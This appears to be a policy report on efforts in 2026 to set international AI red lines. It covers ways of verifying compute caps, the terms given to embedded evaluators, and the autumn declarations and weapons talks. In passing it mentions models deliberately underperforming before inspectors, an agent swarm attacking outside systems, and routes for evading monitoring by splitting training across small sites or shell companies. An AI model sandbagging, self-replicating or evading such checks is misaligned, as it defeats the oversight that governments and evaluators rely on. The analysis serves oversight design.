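China also makes some of its own chips, and sales records from Nvidia and TSMC would not include Huawei's. For a registry to be complete, China would have to open its own factories' records. However, China's smaller stock of chips makes it harder for the country to hide a frontier training run. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The main reason for the gap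 was that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. Applying a rule like this requires knowing who the customers are, and cloud providers already have that information.

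Cloud providers could report every customer whose use passes a set amount. Using 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100 hours at 40% of peak speed, which costs $1.4 million at Clark's price of $2 an hour. A customer could try to stay unnoticed by splitting the work between several providers or shell companies, so a regulator would have to add up the use reported for all customers with the same real owner. The reports would also miss companies that train in their own data centres, as Google does.

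A country can collect satellite images of a rival and estimate its power use without its permission. Harack and colleagues think that these methods give a rough picture of the rival's investment in computing, but don't show what the computers do. They are therefore useful for detecting a secret site with 100,000 chips, but nearly useless for detecting one with 80.

### Checking what the chips did

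Suppose Heron's developer declares that it trained the model on 10,000 H100s for 88 days, which at 40% of peak speed gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors can count the chips, but they also want to know whether some were training a different model.

Under Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) occasionally saves a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later pick chips at random, and the developer must match each saved copy to a declared transcript. The two sides then re-run parts of the training to confirm that the transcript produces those weights. A saved copy that fits no declared run is evidence of a secret training run. The developer can hand over hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, instead of the weights and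 data.

Inspectors can make these checks practical by sampling. If the developer had used a tenth of its chips for a secret model, and each of those chips still held a copy that would reveal it, checking 44 chips at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If it had used one chip in a hundred, inspectors would need to check about 460 for the same chance. Re-running a 1% sample of Heron's training would take around nine days on 1,000 H100s.

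All this assumes that the firmware reports accurately. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about the program it's running. Cloud companies already use some forms of attestation to protect their customers. But a state that owns the building where the chip is kept can open the chip and try to extract the key, and a Chinese inspector might suspect that the American designer had built in a back door. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved technical problems and warn that countries may have to replace insecure chips altogether. They also want safeguards against abuse, because a mechanism for checking a chip might also let someone switch it off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

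Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, so that a trusted computer can compare the traffic with the declared program. Power meters show roughly how much the chips were used in total, which inspectors can compare with the declared work. Countries could fit both to existing data centres.

The accounting has to be accurate, though. If Heron's developer claimed that its chips ran at 30% of peak speed when they really ran at 40%, the declaration would leave out 7.5 × 10^24 operations, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1's pre-training took. To notice the gap, inspectors would need their own estimate of how efficiently the declared program should run. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates among the open research problems.

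Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the technology than these problems might suggest. One of their schemes needs only simple monitoring hardware in each data centre and a shared facility, inspected by both sides, where computers can analyse confidential data and release only the verdict. They concluded that the scheme could work even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms. But five years from their report is mid-2030, and Amodei worries about what could happen within 6 to 12 months.

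### Asking the staff

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, so Baker and colleagues think countries could set them up with relatively little preparation. Interviewers could question engineers separately about what they worked on and look for contradictions between their answers. A whistleblower programme would let staff report violations confidentially to inspectors, and would protect and perhaps reward those who did.

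Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a hidden training run when more people know about it. If each of 100 people has a 1% chance of reporting the run, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 63%. With ten people it is under 10%. A government that wanted to cheat would choose a small, loyal team and might threaten their families. Better lie detectors could help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

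Some evidence suggests that many staff at Western companies would cooperate. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models signed an open letter calling for tools that could slow automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, but signing a letter alongside one's chief executive is much easier than reporting one's employer. The letter is also little evidence of how staff at a secret government laboratory in any country would act.

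### Distributed training, inference and efficiency research

A cheater could spread one training run over many small sites. Fifty offices with 16 H100s each would be individually small enough to avoid monitoring under the draft treaty, but their 800 chips could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks if spreading them out lost no efficiency. Training over ordinary internet connections usually does lose efficiency, but Harack and colleagues assume that the losses will become minimal and conclude that inspectors must cover small data centres as well as large ones. If sites are too small to detect, verification depends almost entirely on tracking the chips.

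Inference is harder to police. Shavit points out that anyone who has a model's weights can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. Preventing this would mean monitoring people's home computers, which he considers unacceptable. Inspectors could still check large deployments, since serving millions of users takes a data centre. They would also have to check that a company wasn't training a new model on chips it had declared for serving customers. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could look for those connections, but better methods of distributed training would make this check less reliable.

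A country could make a compute cap irrelevant without breaking it by developing more efficient algorithms, and this research may leave hardly any trace. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in 42 minutes. No registry or satellite would reveal work on that scale. If a treaty banned such research, as Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to rely on information from staff, publications and spies.

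### Embedded evaluators

To find out whether Heron can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, inspectors need the model itself, with its trained refusals removed, because a count of operations doesn't measure that ability. For a threshold such as a doubling in the pace of AI research, they also need to see how the company works.

Outside testers have rarely had that much access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often give testers limited information, a restricted version of the model and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

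Testing a model just before its release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test couldn't have caught the OpenAI incident in which a swarm of agents attacked outside computer systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with access like an employee's. It tests models for deceptive behaviour, so it stands to benefit, but its point about timing is sound because a company can use a model to help build its successor for months before the public sees either.

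METR tried a limited version of this kind of checking in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI, and then decided which confidential facts METR could publish.

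In September, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, and more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders responded with an open letter. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell were among the signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and control what they write. The company does not own them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
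- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only for a limited period of review.
- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding.
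- Their access matches that of the senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and includes private conversations with staff.

### What the companies have allowed so far

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Amodei called this the key step in making promises about the pace of AI development verifiable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. The company was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

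METR's first report under this arrangement was the heavily redacted one on the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which appears broader than the letter recommends. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, which is much better than a silent redaction. But the letter lets companies protect intellectual property, so it would probably have permitted many of the same cuts. An evaluation could therefore meet all five conditions and still leave the public unable to check the result.

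OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its access.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment for the work and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

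OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group. She objects that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage the employees an inspector most wants to meet. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

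A short pilot is a reasonable way to start, but it can't show that a continuing promise is being kept, because a company that knew its evaluators would leave after six weeks could postpone whatever it didn't want them to see. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

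The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The September letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of good terms. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers at the company under assessment, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to influence evaluators. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may never be invited back, and that risk can affect the report even if nobody mentions it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Those may help with job offers, but evaluators will still fear losing access as long as the company chooses whom to invite.

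Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Within one country, a law would address most of these problems if it gave evaluators a right of entry, paid them from public funds and let a regulator act on their reports.

A review by an evaluator that the company invited would not satisfy a rival country. China has no particular reason to trust an American non-profit that Anthropic invited in, and the United States would not rely on a Chinese evaluator at DeepSeek. Each would want its own inspectors, or international ones, inside the other's laboratories. Anthropic already withholds evidence that might help rival companies, and it would object far more strongly to showing that evidence to a rival state. Testing models in a sealed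 facility that both sides trust might protect the secrets, but it would reveal little about how quickly a company's research is speeding up. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the company had given them its best model and that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

### How far nuclear safeguards are a useful model

Supporters of verification often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Shavit sees a close parallel with AI. The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, much as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and inspectors have still managed to tell the two uses of centrifuges apart. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one by one to see what AI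 inspectors could borrow. One useful method, which Baker and colleagues mention, is to treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, so that inspectors don't always have to find the secret site.

Compute is physically harder to track than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium when it enters and leaves a plant, and any that is missing must still be somewhere. But a chip that has performed 10^25 operations looks the same as one that has been idle, and the model it helped train can be copied in minutes. The IAEA also has a stable figure for how much material is enough for a bomb, about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, whereas the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model is uncertain and falls every year.

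The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and requires inspections mainly of everyone else. An AI agreement with the same structure would exempt the United States and China, where nearly all the frontier developers are. The treaties in which Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their missiles are a closer match, because each side let the other's inspectors into its own bases. However, those inspectors were counting missiles, while inspectors for an AI agreement would be checking systems that private companies use every day to serve customers.

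## What was to be agreed by the end of 2026, and what was agreed?

By 6 December 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines for AI, and none had begun negotiating a treaty that would contain them. Between 21 September and 30 November, national leaders, companies and the UN Secretary-General issued declarations, voluntary promises and proposals, but none of these legally prevents a developer from training or releasing a model. A separate appeal for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 failed too. On 21 November, the 128 countries in the UN convention that covers such weapons gave experts until 2028 to draft a text, and left open whether it would be binding.

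### The Global Call and its deadline

The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the campaign for red lines on 22 September 2025, at a meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers were CeSIA, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the time of the announcement, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers.

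By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories include senior staff at companies that red lines would restrict, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. They signed as individuals, and neither company has signed, though Z.ai, a Chinese developer of language models, has. Most of the politicians on the list are former leaders or members of parliaments, so the list shows that many influential people are worried but does not bind any government.

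The organisers have described the goal for the end of 2026 in several ways, some much easier to achieve than others. The main text asks for an agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes the same demand as an "international political agreement", which usually means a joint promise by governments without the legal force of a treaty. The organisers' suggested timetable is more modest still. By the end of 2026, either someone would introduce a UN General Assembly resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a ministerial statement launching talks on a treaty.

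Even if ministers had launched talks in December 2026, they would still have had to negotiate the treaty itself. The organisers want it to contain a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. National governments would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations, and a technical body modelled on the IAEA could check compliance.

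The organisers chose 2026 because they thought waiting longer would leave governments less room to act and make cross-border harm much more likely. They pointed out that in 2025 leading companies rated the biological risk of their own newest models between medium and high. They also cited a 2024 Google DeepMind forecasting exercise in which experts thought AI might be able to copy itself and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. An agreement by the end of 2026 would have come just before that median date.

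### The campaign's plan for 2026

The organisers suggested several steps towards an agreement. Willing countries would raise red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on red lines that are clear enough to verify. States would endorse a first set at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce a fuller list in Geneva in July.

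Neither the Delhi summit nor the Global Dialogue produced a list of red lines. The campaign's organisers held a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but they mention no endorsement of red lines by the governments there in their own account of the campaign's progress, and the New Delhi declaration did not contain any. The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and states did not use it to agree on prohibitions. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework on AI risks, which the Dialogue had not delivered.

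The campaign did make some progress outside these meetings. In its first six months it held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. Representatives of the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark took part, as did researchers from American and Asian AI companies. The organisers report that the same six risks came up independently every time:

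- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- harm to children.

They see this as a sign that countries may be converging on what is unacceptable. The evidence is weak, because the same campaign convened all the workshops and people who attend a workshop on red lines are probably sympathetic to the idea. It is also much easier to agree on a list of topics than on a prohibition. Nearly everyone would put cyberattacks on such a list, including OpenAI, which had released a model with Critical hacking ability by September.

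The work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons may be a more promising start. In March 2026, the organisation reported on ways people could misuse AI in connection with chemical weapons. Its member states have already banned the weapons themselves. They would only have to decide which uses of AI violate or undermine that ban, whereas negotiators on self-improvement would have no existing agreement to build on.

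### The other 2026 deadline: autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select targets and apply force without human intervention. The Global Call lists them as an example of a red line, and governments have been discussing them at the UN for more than a decade. The talks are a useful test of whether governments can agree on a red line when they already have a forum, a large majority in favour and a deadline.

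The deadline came from Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In a joint appeal, they asked states to negotiate a binding treaty and to conclude the negotiations by 2026. UNODA's *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023), a notice from the UN's disarmament office, dates the appeal to 5 October 2023. ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* gives the full text, including the deadline.

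Guterres and Spoljaric wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and they gave weapons controlled by machine learning as an example. For other autonomous weapons, states would limit the targets, the amount of force, and where, when and for how long armed forces could use them. People would have to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time.

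By August 2026 states had not begun to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported a second joint appeal, which warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". In the ICRC text of that appeal, the two organisations no longer ask for a finished treaty in 2026. They ask for negotiations to begin "now", and describe the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the clearest path to them.

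The main legal dispute at the conference was whether existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia thinks it is, on the grounds that the laws of war already cover autonomous technologies. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Russia had argued earlier that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

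Both sides accept that an army may not deliberately attack civilians, with or without AI. They disagree about cases such as a commander sending out a drone to choose its own targets across a city for ten hours. Under existing law, lawyers can argue about whether the commander took enough care. A treaty could settle the matter by limiting the area and the number of hours. Guterres and Spoljaric similarly warned in 2023 that, without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply.

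Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. However, the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened over the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for new international law, so he was not neutral about the result, but other reports agree with him about how the talks ended.

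| Time | What the text would have states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
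| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" until the end. A mandate to negotiate prohibitions would have committed governments to bargaining over what to ban. Under the final wording, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Russia, the United States or any other party can then block a binding version.

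Countries other than Russia and the United States also had doubts. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. A Brazilian diplomat explained that supporters of a treaty softened their position in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

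ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The best argument for the compromise is that experts can now write rules that governments could adopt quickly if Russian or American policy changed. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

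Løvold thinks that supporters of a treaty must now look outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows how much support they could draw on in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Coalitions of smaller states have already negotiated treaties without the largest military powers, banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017. Such a treaty could make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build them. It would still restrain some possible users, because autonomous weapons need far less computing power than frontier models and many countries could make them. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China, however, would leave out nearly every company it was meant to restrain.

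### The declarations of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland, Norway and 18 other countries published a joint appeal that leaders of other countries could also sign. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the first signatories, who include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, France, Britain, India and Japan are not on the first list.

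The signatories want companies to accept mandatory tests before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

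This last idea is the closest that any group of governments came in 2026 to an international capability threshold. Crossing it would require governments to meet, but would not stop a company. If the institution had existed, governments might already have met twice, once over GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability and once over Anthropic's announcement about automated research. Without it, no government had to respond to either. The institution would need its own thresholds, because a company that could rewrite the threshold could also decide whether governments met.

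The UN Security Council discussed AI two days later, on 23 September. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. The Paris Call, a declaration signed in November, cites the meeting as part of the groundwork for cooperation but mentions no decision.

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, unrelated to the ban on superintelligence that campaigners want. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards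 for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. It commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. The signatories stress the "urgency" of results in transparency, incident reporting and verification. But they promise outside testing only "where appropriate", and set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

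Al Jazeera reported on 23 November, two days after the weapons conference ended, that Guterres wanted countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it.

A week later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so it is a better forum than the Paris meeting for reaching the countries that matter most. But it also works by consensus, so Burnham could face pressure to weaken the text, which is what defeated the seven countries in Geneva.

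| 2026 text or meeting | Names a red line? | Sets a threshold? | Binding? | Verification | Date for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, February | No | No | No | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, July | No | No | No | None | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Only the principle of human control | No, but refers to future thresholds | No | Asks for independent evaluators; a possible international institution | None |
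| Security Council meeting, 23 September | None reported | None reported | No decision reported | None reported | None reported |
| White House Accord, 29 September | None reported | None reported | No | Outside auditors hired by the companies | 31 December 2026 for auditors; 31 January 2027 for standards |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No | No | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
| Weapons convention decision, 21 November | No | No | Legal form undecided | Undecided | Report by 2028 |
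| Guterres's request, 23 November | No | No | No | Asks for independent oversight | Within a year |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Only the principle of human control | None announced | Legal form undecided | Independent checks proposed | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

Governments and companies were more willing to set dates for meetings, drafts and audits than to set limits on AI. They also agreed more readily that someone independent should check AI systems than on what those systems must never do. Starting with independent checks makes sense if nobody yet knows where to put the limits, because evaluators can gather the evidence needed to decide, but they have nothing to enforce until limits are set.

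The September appeal and Burnham's proposal share the principle of human control, which is arguably a red line but isn't yet precise enough to serve as one. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests making such a principle testable by having experts describe one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then narrow the grey area between them.

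A model that writes code which an engineer reads and approves might clearly be under human control, while one that trains and releases its own successor without anyone's knowledge would clearly not be. Anthropic's research lies between the two, since Claude writes most of its own code but people still choose many of the experiments. Countries could all endorse human control and still disagree about whether Anthropic had lost control.

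### The American position

The Trump administration is willing to control AI companies itself but objects to international bodies doing so. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, a stronger intervention than any of the autumn declarations would allow.

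The United States took a similar view of autonomous weapons. In Geneva, American diplomats preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before, so the United States would have had to negotiate limits on weapons it was preparing to use.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails on AI, but his government did not act on any such statement in 2026.

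Until inspectors can check what happens inside Chinese data centres, American officials have some reason to prefer domestic rules, which they can apply and change themselves, to a treaty. Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government can act against them within days, while a treaty takes years to negotiate and ratify. A treaty might also restrain American companies more than Chinese ones, because journalists, courts and whistleblowers can expose violations more easily in the United States.

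But US rules don't slow Chinese developers, and they leave other countries dependent on American decisions. The administration has refused to disclose how it tests frontier models, so other governments can't easily judge whether those tests protect their citizens.

The United States has not published a detailed explanation for staying out of the September appeal or the Paris Call. The appeal's proposed institution would set standards and enable verification, which is the kind of international authority that Kratsios rejected. The Paris Call creates no such authority, so his objection applies less to it. The White House may prefer its own accord, which Google and Meta had joined, as had the two leading American developers that signed in Paris.

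### The Chinese position

The Chinese government is more favourable to international rules, at least in principle. It wants the UN to play the central role and developing countries to have an equal say. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China objects to small groups of countries writing rules for everyone else or restricting access to technology.

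The Chinese government already uses something like red lines at home. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* reports that a non-binding Chinese safety framework identifies high-risk uses of AI and recommends avoiding or strictly controlling them. Providers of generative AI must also show that their models won't produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. This rule protects the government's control over information, and many of the campaign's supporters would not want it in an international agreement.

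Chinese researchers have supported the campaign from the beginning. Its signatories include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, as well as research institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. Their support suggests that red lines are acceptable to discuss in China, but it doesn't show that the government would let foreign inspectors into DeepSeek.

China did not publish a detailed explanation for its absence from the two autumn texts either. Its stated preference for the UN could explain its absence from the Paris Call, which was agreed by six countries and ten companies, several of them American. That preference is a weaker explanation for its absence from the September appeal, which asks UN members to act and promises to spread the benefits of AI more evenly. China may have objected to verification, or to joining an appeal that other governments had written.

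American export controls make any agreement about compute more difficult. After years of these controls, Chinese officials may see any Western proposal to limit compute as another attempt to keep China behind, even though a common cap on training compute would hold back American companies more, because they have more chips and larger training runs.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions about using nuclear weapons. This is the only red line that American and Chinese leaders have both accepted, and it is a statement of principle with no inspections or penalties.

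Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails on AI at their summit in 2026, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The campaign would want to publicise any agreement between them, but it reports only a discussion. The two governments had not publicly committed to a threshold, a prohibition or a way of checking each other's companies. The discussion was still useful, because they would have to agree on the danger before they could agree on a limit.

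### Where the goal stood on 6 December 2026

The campaign's main demand was out of reach, because governments had 25 days left to choose the red lines, define them and set up a way to enforce them, and they had not yet started. They had not reached the more modest "political agreement" either. The September appeal came closest, because current heads of government signed it, but they did not say what any AI system or developer must never do.

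The steps in the campaign's timetable were still possible. A diplomat could still introduce a resolution in the General Assembly, or a few ministers could announce talks on a treaty. France held the presidency of the G7 until 31 December and had made AI safety a priority. But no government had publicly announced either step, and each would only have started negotiations.

Countries already had some binding international law on AI before the campaign began. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. It requires its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is largely technology-neutral, so it does not limit training compute or dangerous capabilities. The EU's bans on social scoring, nudification apps and other uses are much more specific,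 but they apply only in the EU. The first of these bans were also in place before the campaign began.

Of the 2026 texts, only the White House Accord led to specific promises due by the end of the year. The six companies promised to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by then.

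## Does setting a date for red lines help or hurt?

A date helps when a government or company has already decided to act and controls the next step. Otherwise it tends to produce vague text or nothing. In October 1996, Canada gave other countries fourteen months to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and 122 did. In May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union set out to propose shared danger thresholds for AI before a summit in February 2025, but the participants agreed on none there.

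### Dates to agree, comply and review

A date to agree is a target for negotiators, such as the Global Call's end of 2026. A date to comply is when people must start following an existing rule, such as 2 December 2026 for makers of nudification apps in the EU. A date to review is when lawmakers must look at a rule again. In a stricter version, called a sunset clause, the rule lapses unless they renew it.

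The landmine ban used all of these except the sunset clause. Canada asked governments to sign by December 1997. The treaty gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its minefields, and it scheduled a review conference for five years after it took effect.

Arguments about AI deadlines often confuse the date for agreeing on a rule with the date for complying with it. Governments could agree on a rule by the end of 2026 and apply it later, even if no company could prove by then that its models will never help with a weapon. That difficulty is a good objection to requiring compliance by that date.

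Supporters of red lines also raise this difficulty. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says developers probably cannot prove that today's language models will stay within a behavioural red line. It argues for requiring that proof anyway, as nuclear regulators set safety requirements even for operators who don't yet know how to build a plant that meets them. If the compliance deadline came before such proof was possible, regulators would have to take current models off the market or accept weak evidence.

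### Why a date to agree might help

Negotiations take years, and AI changes a great deal in that time. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI could go from an "amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the years Congress can take to act. He thought even the most recent policy steps were at least a year behind. If diplomats start only once everyone accepts that the danger has arrived, their treaty will come much too late, so a date may help just by making them start sooner.

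A shared date also helps people who are waiting for each other to act. If only one company adopts strict safeguards, it bears the cost while its competitors' models remain just as dangerous. If all of them have to publish their plans by the same day, each has less to lose by going first. Officials can also plan around a date. In the year after Canada's challenge, governments and campaigners held regional conferences, some to draft the treaty and others to win support for it. Human Rights Watch (2011), which took part in the campaign, recalled that they created "relentless momentum".

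Finally, a fixed date makes it clear when a commitment is overdue, which "as soon as possible" does not. Although a date doesn't force anyone to act, it lets journalists and campaigners name those who missed it.

### Why it might hurt

If people will judge negotiators by whether they have something to sign, negotiators can succeed most easily by deleting whatever is in dispute. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons gave up most of their text for this reason in the last hours of the Geneva conference.

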